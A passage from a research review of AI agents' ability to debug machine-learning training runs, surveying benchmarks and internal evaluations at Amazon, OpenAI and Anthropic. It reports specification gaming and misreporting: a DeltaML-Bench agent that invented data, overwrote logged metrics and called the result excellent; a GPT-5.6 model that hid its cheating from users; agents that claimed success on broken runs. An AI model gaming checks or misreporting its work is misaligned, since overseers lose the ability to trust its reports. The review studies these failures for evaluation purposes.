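Deep4ge can be used to test diagnosis from the record of a training run, without any code. For each epoch, it contains training and validation loss and accuracy, along with 26 other measurements, such as the size of the gradients and the number of NaN values. Of its 14,227 runs, 9,845 are faulty, and each of these is labelled with one of seven categories of fault: training settings, loss function, initial weights, layers, optimiser, activation functions, or regularisation methods such as dropout.

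Jahan tested two standard classifiers on these records but no language model. The better one, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), scored an F1 of 0.825 at telling faulty runs from correct ones. Labeling every run faulty would score 0.818, because most runs are faulty. When faulty and correct runs are weighted equally, the random forest had an accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

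It did better at naming the type of fault in a run known to be faulty, with an average F1 of 0.38 against 0.14 for random guesses. F1 was 0.70 for faults in the initial weights, but 0.08 for optimiser faults and zero for activation function faults. The typical loss curve for optimiser, layer and regularisation faults closely follows that of the correct program.

The weak results may understate what can be learned from the curves. Jahan did not tune the classifiers and gave them only six summary figures for each measurement, such as its average and slope. Some of the "correct" programs may also contain bugs, because Jahan checked that they ran and trained but not that they worked as intended. A language model could combine the curves with the code, which neither classifier saw. Even then, the results might not carry over to large language models, because Deep4ge contains no transformers, the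 type of network on which those models are based.

### Failures spread over several machines

The best measured results on faults that involve several machines come from DistDebug-Bench. Its 11 systems include ZooKeeper and Ray, which distributes Python programs over many machines, but no training jobs. Most of its 120 failures came from errors in logic, timing or error handling, and numerical instability is not among the listed causes. The timing faults are the closest match to faults in large training runs, such as the race condition at ByteDance.

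GPT-6 Astra found 72.6% of the responsible code blocks and Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%, which is practically a tie. Both figures are averages over three attempts at each failure, and the results often differed between attempts. The share of blocks found varied by more than 20 percentage points on 14 of the failures for GPT-6 Astra and on 19 for Opus 5.5.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues trace some of this variation to small differences in how agents search. For one ZooKeeper failure, the decisive error was in a log file that both successful and unsuccessful agents opened. The successful ones searched the file for the word "Exception". The others looked at particular lines or searched for messages about server elections, and found unrelated errors. Logs from a large training run would contain many more such distractions.

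In seven of the failures, the crash occurred in a different component from the fault, and the report named none of the responsible code. These cases are the most like a NaN that appears far from its source. In them, 12 of the 17 combinations of model and agent software found less than 40% of the responsible blocks. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but this fits the much weaker results across all reports that don't name the faulty code.

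A poor diagnosis may also be worse than no diagnosis. In a small trial on six bugs, a repair agent edited a block responsible for the bug in 50% of attempts when given a good diagnosis, 11% when given no diagnosis and 0% when given a poor one.

### Tracing real training faults at Amazon

*Plumbline* (November 2026) describes an Amazon agent system that examined five newly released language models on three training frameworks in September and October 2026. The system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

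The loss can look healthy in such cases because it measures only how well the model fits its targets. Training can lower the loss even if the targets are wrong or the program has loaded the wrong weights. When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of weight matrices in all 32 experts. The matrices are square, so their shapes still matched. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. In another model, the training targets left out the token that ends a reply, so the model did not learn when to stop.

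At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed those stability checks. Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32. One such check runs a single training step in the framework and in the model's official code, then compares the gradients:

relative error = size of the difference ÷ size of the reference gradient

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, eight processors shared the work of each layer. The program added up their contributions to one set of gradients, then mistakenly added the eight identical totals together, which made those gradients eight times too large (a relative error of 7). The check fails when the error exceeds four times the normal variation. Sound runs reached 3.44 times that variation and known faults started at 4.35, so the limit lies in a fairly narrow gap.

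When a check or a run fails, a coding agent narrows its search for the cause from the whole run to a processor and phase of training, then to a component, an operation and finally a line of code. At each level, it picks the least resource-intensive test that could disprove its current hypothesis.

In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained normally on short texts using eight machines but ran out of memory on texts of up to 4,914 tokens. According to the logs, each processor in the last part of the model had requested hundreds of gigabytes at once, which suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the text. The agent reproduced the error on just one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. It then read the code, traced the problem to an operation in the attention layer, and confirmed this with a small test on an ordinary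 processor. A formula based on that code matched all 16 logged memory requests exactly.

At Amazon, a human reviewer sets the task, approves the agent's plan and decides on critical changes, such as a fix that would alter what a check tests. If the agent runs out of hypotheses that a single job can test, the reviewer chooses what to do next. The agent cannot change the rules for passing a check. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and the reviewer confirms the finding before any team hears of it.

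Of the 61 diagnoses, 50 traced the problem to the responsible code. This is strong evidence that agents with good checks and human supervision can trace faults in large training runs. The 61 include only problems the system found, and the number it missed is unknown, so the result can't be treated as a benchmark score. *Plumbline* also doesn't name the language model or test what it could do without the checks or the reviewer.

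### Finding the machine behind a NaN loss

The SIGMA team at Microsoft used language models on a real NaN failure. In July 2025, a training job on 2,048 processors stopped after many of them reported NaN in the loss. The failure had spread so quickly that its origin was unclear.

Three agents divided the work. One suggested possible causes, such as a fault in a processor or its memory. Another wrote code to compare each machine with the others and with its own past behaviour. A faulty machine should stand out because machines in a training job do nearly the same thing at the same time. The last agent judged the results and resumed the search if they were inconclusive.

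The first round left seven suspect machines, all of which had slowed down early. After adding logs and measurements from recent jobs, the agents settled on one machine that had repeatedly produced abnormal log entries and whose trouble began closest to the first NaN. Engineers confirmed the diagnosis by removing that machine from the job.

The agents found the right machine by searching hundreds of measurements per processor, which would have taken people much longer. But they did not have to identify a faulty operation or repair any code. The team also selected this case as one of two examples from a system that was still in development and that engineers were using offline. The team does not report how many failures the agents misdiagnosed.

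## What scores on machine-learning engineering benchmarks say about debugging

Although almost any machine-learning engineering project involves fixing bugs, rising scores on benchmarks of this work are only weak evidence that agents are getting better at debugging, because an agent can often score well without diagnosing anything. Logs of agents at work are more useful. In them, agents mostly get past errors that stop a program, but they sometimes watch a dead or useless training run for a long time without realising that anything is wrong.

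### What the benchmarks involve

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known benchmarks, tests agents on 75 Kaggle competitions. The agent receives a competition's description and data and has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It can check that the file has the right format but does not learn its score. A grader then works out where the predictions would have ranked among the human competitors. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour.

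The best agent in 2024 combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, software that prompts a model to write and improve many programs for the same competition. Chan and colleagues found that agents did well where standard methods were enough but "struggle to debug issues and recover from missteps". Scores have risen a great deal since then:

| System | Date of result | Time limit | Attempts with a medal |
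|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| MLEvolve | February 2026 | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| Disarray | February 2026 | 24 hours | 77.8% |
| Iris | August 2026 | 12 hours | 64.9% |

The two February results come from the official leaderboard on the benchmark's GitHub page, *mle bench*. Disarray's developers acknowledge that it uses test labels that leak into some competitions' data, so its score isn't comparable with the others. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) describes Iris, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Newer Claude models would probably do better.

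Iris produced a valid file for all 75 competitions. In 2024, 83% of o1-preview's attempts and 55% of GPT-4o's produced one. Crashes and malformed files therefore no longer limit the best systems much.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks in *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The tasks included speeding up a low-level routine and training GPT-2 to answer questions, and each came with a starting solution and a way to score progress. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

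The agents in that comparison used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but they tried new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts did. The comparison counted the best of several attempts. At least one of the seven tasks, Fix Embedding, involves repair, but the overall score combines it with the other six.

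### How agents can score well without debugging

An agent in MLE-bench starts without a program, so nearly all the bugs it encounters are in code it has just written. The benchmark therefore hardly tests the ability to work out what each line of somebody else's code was meant to do, which is a large part of fixing their training run. Debugging can also improve separately from writing code. Training on repair tasks made Wu and colleagues' small model better at fixing BuggyMLE's programs but not at writing programs from scratch.

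The agent can also throw code away. AIDE keeps a tree of up to 500 complete programs in one run and can continue from any of them, so if one fails, it can go back to one that worked or write another. A company usually can't do that with a data pipeline that has grown over several years.

Repeated attempts raise the score as well. Chan and colleagues estimated how often an agent would win at least one medal in *k* attempts at a competition. If *c* out of *n* recorded runs won a medal, the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, include a winner is:

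chance = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. If 2 of 16 runs won a medal, the chance of winning at least one is 12.5% with one attempt and 77% with eight, even though the agent's skill is the same. Across all the competitions, allowing eight attempts roughly doubled o1-preview's score, from 16.9% to 34.1%.

Newer systems also benefit from retries. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%, counting the best of three runs. The system in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals in 40.9% of the 22 easiest competitions on its first pass, and in 77.3% after repeated rounds in which it saved skills for later use. Retrying is a legitimate way to build a good model, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well an agent diagnoses a particular failure.

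Someone also has to pick the best of the agent's attempts. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) distinguishes between picking by the agent's own validation score and by the hidden test score. Someone with a failing training run has only the validation score, which would be misleading if validation didn't detect the bug.

MLE-bench grades an agent's predictions without checking whether the program is sound, so a bug can raise the score. In one competition, the task is to predict which online requests for a free pizza will succeed, and one column in the data gives away the answer by naming the giver, if known. An engineer debugging a real pipeline should remove this column, but an agent that uses it in MLE-bench can get a perfect score. The benchmark's own code also contains silent bugs. In a speech-recognition competition, it lets speakers from the training set appear in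 the test set. The maintainers list these faults on *mle bench* but have postponed the fixes to avoid invalidating earlier results.

A less reliable system can win more medals. *MLE-World* (2026) compared several ways of choosing an agent's experiments. Plain AIDE won gold in 11.8% of attempts, twice as often as a method called Fusion. But it produced a valid solution only 78% of the time, compared with 96% for Fusion, and it ranked worse on average. One competition supplied 17 of the 31 gold medals in these experiments. In another, 150 human teams have a perfect score of 1, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal.

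High scores may not carry over to other machine-learning work either. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested leading agents, including AIDE, on medical-imaging challenges. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile relative to human experts, partly because of engineering failures and partly because the agents lacked medical knowledge.

### From a hanging import to invented data

Code from published research is closer to what an engineer might inherit. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) contains 48 tasks built from the repositories of recent papers, on subjects from medical images to traffic. The agent receives the paper, its code and data, and its reported score, and succeeds if it beats that score by any amount.

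The code is unfamiliar but unlikely to be badly broken. The researchers began with about 380 candidate repositories and gave human workers 15 to 20 minutes to install each one and find its data. They dropped any that had missing modules or whose training did not start, which probably removed many of the cases where debugging would have mattered most.

Moukpe and colleagues tested two models from 2025, each with two kinds of agent software. Modular is a general loop for using tools. ARG, the researchers' own system, explores several versions of a solution, backtracks, and analyses failures before it tries again. An audit looked for specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the scoring script without doing the task, for example by faking a result. Each agent had four attempts of up to 6 hours at every task, and two of up to 12 hours:

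| Agent | Success, 6 hours | Success, 12 hours | Gaming, 6 hours | Gaming, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these successes may not be real. On a task about spotting industrial defects, the detailed results list all four of Claude's 6-hour Modular runs as both successes and gaming, with an average improvement of zero.

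In one of the Claude runs, the agent resorted to faking after its debugging failed. The task was to predict a property of molecules with a model called NeuralWalker, and the error to beat was 0.065. The agent read the code and planned sensible improvements, but then ran into missing libraries, a batching function that rejected the program's data type, and two arrays whose sizes differed by one. After about two hours it abandoned NeuralWalker for a simpler network and then an even smaller one, but both hit a 30-minute time limit.

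The agent then ran a good diagnostic test. Plain Python printed a message normally, but `import torch`, the line that loads PyTorch, had not finished after 60 seconds, so shrinking the network further would not help. The agent should then have investigated why the import hung, perhaps by looking for processes left over from the earlier runs. Instead, it wrote that it would do without PyTorch.

It generated random inputs and random target values centred on 0.065, although that number was the error to beat, not a typical value of the molecular property. To pass the benchmark's checks, it also overwrote the number of training batches and the recorded drop in loss, and padded the saved model with random numbers to make the file large enough.

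In a run that the audit caught, the agent reported an error of 0.0264 and called the result excellent. It was poor even on the invented data. The targets had a standard deviation of 0.02, so a program that always output 0.065 would have had an average error of about 0.016.

Moukpe and colleagues sorted 45 flagged runs by method, although the rates in the table imply that about 140 runs were flagged. In 23 of the 45, the agent replaced real data with made-up data. In 15 it swapped the required model for a trivial one, and in 12 it wrote the result directly into the code. Some runs involved more than one of these methods.

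Repeated technical failures, such as missing dependencies or running out of memory, occurred in 89% of the runs with gaming. Agents may fake results when they can't get the code to work, but honest runs may have had just as many failures, and the researchers give no figure for those. They also did not measure how often the audit misses gaming, so the zeros for ARG don't prove that its design prevents gaming.

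### Good models that would not load

Sometimes the training works but the program saves the model in a form that nobody else can use. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents 40 to 120 minutes to train a model for each of seven tasks, from imitating Shakespeare to classifying molecules. Each agent attempted each task five times, starting from a baseline training script, for a total of 245 runs. A script that the agents could not change then loaded and scored each saved model.

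In three runs on the Shakespeare task, two by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one by Claude Opus 4.6, the model worked but the scoring script could not load it. The agents had used PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile()`, which wraps the model and adds a prefix to the name of every saved parameter, so `head.weight` becomes `_orig_mod.head.weight`. The saved names therefore did not match the names the script required.

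The fix is to save the original model's parameters instead of the wrapper's. Claude Opus 4.7 used `torch.compile()` in all five of its runs without this problem, and Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus also avoided it. GPT-5.5 often ran the official scoring script on its saved models before it finished, which would have exposed the mismatch. The agents never saw the failure in the three lost runs, so those runs are better evidence of how well agents check finished work than of how well they diagnose bugs.

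Qwen lost two other runs to bugs. In one, the compiled model crashed during training, and the agent could not delete the line responsible because its edits did not match the file's whitespace. In the other, the program varied the colours of training images, a common technique, but also tried to do this to the masks that record what each pixel shows, and the image library raised an error. Without that error, the program would have silently corrupted its own labels. Qwen diagnosed this bug correctly and wrote three corrected scripts, but none finished training in time.

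Only six of the 245 runs ended without a valid score, and one of those was a refusal by Opus 4.7, not a bug. Failures this rare can't explain much of the difference between the agents' scores. On five of the seven tasks, a single training detail decided the winner. For example, Sonnet 4.6 won the task of labelling pixels in photographs by averaging its predictions over each image and its mirror images. The count of six would miss any silent bug that only lowered a run's score, because that run would still be valid.

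### Training runs that had silently stopped

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five recent conference papers and removed each paper's new method from its code. It left in the older methods that the paper had used for comparison, and the agent had to beat the best of them. The software was set up in advance so that installation problems would not count against the agents.

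An agent running GPT-5 beat the older methods in one of 15 runs and completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks. In that run it also beat the paper's own method, so the low success rate is due more to unreliability than to a fixed limit on the model's ability.

The agent might have failed because its ideas were poor or because it could not make them work. To find out which mattered more, the researchers gave it a short description of the missing method. It still did not beat the older methods, and they concluded that execution was the bigger obstacle. The evidence is thin, because few runs included the hint and it did seem to help on one task. For a method of splitting materials-science text into tokens, the agent reached 83% of the paper's result with the hint and at most 49% without it.

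The logs give clearer evidence of missed silent bugs. In one run with hints, the agent had to train simulated robots partly on artificial experience from a generator. The generator never produced any, and the log showed a count of zero at every checkpoint. The agent still wrote that its pipeline was "in strong state" when the average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the best of the older methods.

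In another run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 launched a training job whose log stopped growing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, the agent checked the log six times and found the same timestamp and file size. It remarked that the log was stuck but decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer, when the training had crashed. The agent noticed the symptom, which is often the hardest step with a silent bug, but misdiagnosed the cause.

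Agents also made the opposite mistake. One saw empty logs from three parallel jobs, assumed they had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute these errors to agents checking only whether a process exists or the graphics processor is busy, not whether training is progressing. Comparing each log with its earlier version would help, but simple prompting did not solve the problem.

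OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 63% of the sub-tasks, compared with 43% for Claude Code, and the researchers noted its strong debugging. These models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

### Two projects in which agents did all the engineering

The best evidence in the agents' favour comes from two longer projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, mainly for weak experiments and unsupported conclusions.

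The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran them, which the researchers patched. When four rented machines kept crashing and restarting, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

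The agents also caught mistakes that produced no error message. When a new experiment seemed to reverse the main finding of one project, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught all five.

These two projects support the optimistic view, and the researchers had little reason to exaggerate the agents' abilities. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge in an essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that their position could influence their work. But two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. That would take something more like OpenAI's internal measurements.

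Completing the engineering also means only that the experiments ran and produced results. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code for signs of hidden or misrepresented results but do not report searching for silent bugs. The agent found the statistical mistake after a surprising result, and a similar mistake that produced the result it expected might have gone unnoticed.

This matters because the agents gave up on ideas quickly. In the project on changed data, the agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. A silent bug can make a good idea look bad, so an experienced researcher would often check the code before dropping a promising approach. The study does not report whether any of the six failed because of a bug.

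## How models do on real failures inside AI companies

The best published result on real failures inside an AI company comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, its model GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of a set of bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. This is strong evidence that agents can explain faults in private research code. However, researchers had already noticed all of these bugs, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would have noticed them. OpenAI has also estimated how often agents finish the work researchers give them, but mostly for other kinds of task.

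### OpenAI-Proof Q&A and why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI used to test its models on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of research and engineering problems that had delayed its own projects. It dropped the test in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, explains that some of the problems turned out to be "not solvable under test conditions", which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI retired another older test, Monorepo-Bench, partly because models were getting close to the top score.

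The card doesn't give the number of unsolvable problems, so readers can't correct the earlier scores. Suppose 8 of a test's 20 problems are impossible. An agent that solves a quarter of the other 12 scores 3 out of 20, or 15%, and a perfect agent scores only 60%.

OpenAI doesn't explain what made the problems unsolvable either. The test environment may have lacked the decisive evidence, for example because a log no longer existed or the failure appeared only on thousands of processors. An engineer at the company could have asked a colleague or rerun the job.

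The best response to an impossible problem is to report that the cause is still unknown, but a test that counts only correct answers gives an agent that does this the same score as one that invents a cause. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. OpenAI reports that Sol often played down its cheating or left it out of its summary for the user, while calling it cheating in its own reasoning. This matters in practice because a researcher who gave such a model an unsolvable bug might receive a convincing report of a fix that hadn't worked.

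Even if every problem is solvable, an agent that fails all 20 could still have a success rate of up to about 14% on problems of that kind (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The problems are also unusually hard, because a bug that somebody fixes in ten minutes doesn't hold up a project. So a low score would show that agents can't take over the worst cases, but they might still fix most everyday bugs.

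A bug that takes people days to fix may be easier for an agent if the fault lies somewhere in thousands of files and logs, which the agent can search quickly. But if each attempt to reproduce the failure needs a six-hour training run, the agent has to wait as long as a person would.

### 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments

The replacement is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which contains 41 real bugs from research experiments at OpenAI. Experienced researchers originally took hours to days to solve them. OpenAI regards debugging as a possible early sign of broader research ability, because it often requires searching through a lot of information without building new infrastructure.

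In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra did better on this test than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra then outscored Sol with 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of 41 bugs. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from a little over 60% to a little under 90%.

That is still below the level OpenAI would treat as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a category in its policy on severe risks. Both system cards state that the models solve "only a subset" of difficult debugging tasks. By September, that subset was more than three quarters of the test, so the wording is more cautious than the result.

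The test has two advantages over most of the public ones. The code is private, so a model can't have read the fix on a public website, as it could with the bugs in defect4ML, though the cards don't rule out that OpenAI trained its models on its own internal records. The list of bugs is also fixed in advance, so any bug a model fails to solve counts against it. Amazon's *Plumbline*, by contrast, can't count the problems its system missed.

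The main weakness is that the 41 bugs are all ones that researchers noticed and later solved. If the bugs they missed or never managed to explain are harder, 78% overstates how well Astra would do on everything that goes wrong at OpenAI.

OpenAI also doesn't say what it gives the agent or how it grades answers. It describes the task as one to "find and resolve" bugs, but in discussing the results it mentions only a better ability to identify likely causes. A model might therefore pass by naming the cause without producing a working repair. Such a pass would still be useful evidence against the symptom view, but it wouldn't show that the model's repairs work.

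The agent probably usually receives some description of what went wrong, since OpenAI says the evaluation also includes six tasks that give the model no hint about what to look for. Such a description could matter a lot, because users' reports of what went wrong were the most useful single hint in SWE-sweep.

The six tasks without hints come closer to testing whether a model can notice a silent bug. The model has to rediscover misbehaviour or bad training environments that researchers had found in real experiments. A training environment sets tasks for a model and rewards it for doing them well. If the model can earn the reward through a shortcut, training runs without an error and the score rises, but the model learns the wrong thing. With only six tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 17 percentage points, so they can't measure this ability precisely.

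It is also unclear how many of the 41 bugs came from large training runs. OpenAI warns that another test in the same set, which asks agents to speed up the training of a small language model on one processor, doesn't show that they can operate the largest training runs. Similar caution applies to the debugging score, because Astra might explain most faults in ordinary experiments and still fail on one like the race condition in ByteDance's large training run.

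### How often agents finish the work they receive

OpenAI's researchers also give agents a great deal of everyday work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's attempt to measure how often the agents succeed. A classifier agent judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain.

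OpenAI published new estimates in November with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates of success without human intervention:

| Work given to agents | Period in 2026 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
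| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

Leaving out uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, makes such figures less informative about silent bugs. A repaired crash is easy to confirm because the program runs again, but a researcher who asks why a model is slightly worse than expected may never get a confirmed answer, and the task would then drop out of the figures. The classifier could also count a task as a success when the agent's code runs but contains a silent bug that nobody has noticed.

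Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so the success rate can change even if the agents stay the same. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26 of every 100 tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers then learn what agents are good at and assign them 72 routine tasks out of every 100, the same agents complete 46%. OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks may have changed in this way.

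The effect can also lower the success rate, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve. The September post describes researchers delegating more high-level and longer work over time, so at least part of the increase in the success rate is probably a real improvement.

Under the no-intervention requirement, an agent that needs even one hint does not count as successful. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so agents succeeded on tasks of that length more than twice as often when human help was allowed. The higher success rate may be more relevant to a company that wants its bugs fixed.

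Astra solved 78% of bugs that took people hours to days, while agents finished only 46% of ordinary tasks of two to four hours. Differences between the two kinds of problem may explain the gap. A test problem has a known answer, and OpenAI presumably made sure this time that the agent could reach it. An ordinary task may depend on a preference that the researcher never wrote down. People also spend much of their time on a bug searching for the cause, and the fix may be a single line, so an agent that finds the cause quickly can save much of that time. There are fewer such shortcuts when building something that takes a person three hours.

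### Monitoring and troubleshooting

OpenAI's highest estimate, 79%, is for monitoring, in which an agent checks whether a training run is still making progress and whether its measurements look normal. This is not a debugging score, because monitoring mostly involves noticing a problem, and finding out why the run failed is a separate task.

Even as a measure of how well agents notice problems, the 79% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs had problems. If 80 of 100 runs are healthy, an agent that always reports that all is well will be right 80% of the time and miss all 20 failures. OpenAI's agents surely do better than that, but the figure alone doesn't show how many failures they caught.

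An agent can also notice a problem but explain it wrongly, as the ResearchGym agent did when it misread its stuck training log. Depending on the instructions, an agent could succeed at a monitoring task by reporting the stuck log and leaving the diagnosis to a person.

The 25% figure is for writing new code to serve models, so it doesn't measure repair either. This code has to be fast as well as correct, and the silent errors in vLLM and SGLang show how easily it can go wrong. Agents may fail because they can't debug their own code or because they can't make it fast enough.

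OpenAI's evidence on troubleshooting is indirect. In its September post, OpenAI writes that, according to staff, agents "excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure". Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours where several teams helped researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

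This is good evidence that researchers now take many of their problems to agents first, and they probably wouldn't keep doing so without getting useful answers. But the number of questions is a poor measure of whether the answers are right. A researcher who accepts a plausible but wrong explanation stops asking, just like one whose problem is solved, and nobody asks for help with a bug they haven't noticed. Infrastructure problems are also often obvious, for example when a job doesn't start, so agents may be much better at these than at finding out why a finished run gave a poor result.

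### Anthropic, METR and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has published an example of its model Claude debugging a failure but no success rate, so it's unclear how often Claude gets the diagnosis wrong. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company says Claude worked out why a pipeline had failed, fixed it and tested the result, then left an engineer to decide whether the fix should go live.

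Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the human time they would take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Debugging is only part of this research and development, so a company's engineers could still diagnose the hardest failures even if agents did much of its research.

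In an outside study of Anthropic, METR, the nonprofit behind RE-Bench, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Speeding up research this much would be harder if agents often failed to debug research code, though they could still save time by writing code and running experiments while people fixed the difficult bugs. The study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

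METR also detected so much cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that it did not consider the result a robust measure of the model's ability. OpenAI attributes this behaviour to better instruction following and to training that makes the model more persistent. Persistence is useful in debugging, where finding the cause may take many failed attempts, but it makes careful grading more important. OpenAI's account of its 41-bug test doesn't mention any check for cheating, although its descriptions of some other tests in the same set do.

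Google DeepMind appears to have published no comparable figures on how well its models debug the company's own training code.

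## Where the tests fall short of real diagnosis

An engineer whose model scores lower than expected has one version of the code, doesn't know whether it contains a bug, and may wait hours for each new run. None of the main tests puts an agent in that position. Their most serious gap is that they include no bug-free code, so they can't measure how often agents report bugs that aren't there.

### How the main tests compare

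The table compares six tests: BuggyMLE by Wu and colleagues, Bench the Weights by Faro and colleagues, the LeetCode faults of Daxerer and colleagues, SilentTrain Bench from *Aligning Autoresearch*, the 17 errors in vLLM and SGLang, and OpenAI's 41 research bugs.

| | BuggyMLE | Bench the Weights | LeetCode faults | SilentTrain Bench | vLLM and SGLang errors | OpenAI's 41 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
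| **Origin of bugs** | Injected | Injected | Injected | Real | Real | Real |
| **Agent told of a fault** | Yes | No | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Probably |
| **Correct result known** | Clean score | Clean score | Exact description | Not stated | Usually a correct version | Not stated |
| **Cheap reruns** | Yes | 50 short runs | Only with tools | Yes, within 24 hours | Yes | Not stated |
| **Explanation graded** | No | No | Line only | Along with the repair | Component only | Not stated |
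| **Sound code included** | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **People tested** | No | No | No | No | No | Not under the same conditions |

Bench the Weights is the only test that doesn't mention a fault, but it shows the agent a much better score achieved by "another network", which is a strong hint that something is wrong.

These tests are easier than diagnosing many real failures because the programs can be rerun quickly. Wu and colleagues kept only repositories that ran fast, gave stable scores and responded when the code changed, which excluded the slow and noisy programs where diagnosis is hardest. According to *Plumbline*, tracing a fault in a large training run can require reruns at the same scale as the original.

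If an engineer knows that one of 16 recent changes lowered the score, undoing them one at a time takes up to 15 runs, while undoing half of the remaining candidates each time takes four. The second method saves up to 22 minutes if a run lasts two minutes, and almost three days if it lasts six hours. An agent therefore gains little from choosing its experiments well in a test with quick reruns.

### The cost of false alarms

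Suppose that 5% of repositories contain a bug, and a model flags 80% of those and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 repositories:

| | Repositories | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 50 | 40 |
| Sound | 950 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 |

Only 40 of the 230 flags are right, or about 17%, so an engineer who followed up all of them would waste more than four investigations out of five. On a test with only the 50 buggy repositories, the success rate would be 80%, and a program that flags everything would get a perfect score.

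In general, if a share *b* of repositories contain a bug, and the model flags a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the sound ones:

share of flags that are right = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For half of the flags to be right in this example, the model could flag only about 4% of the sound repositories.

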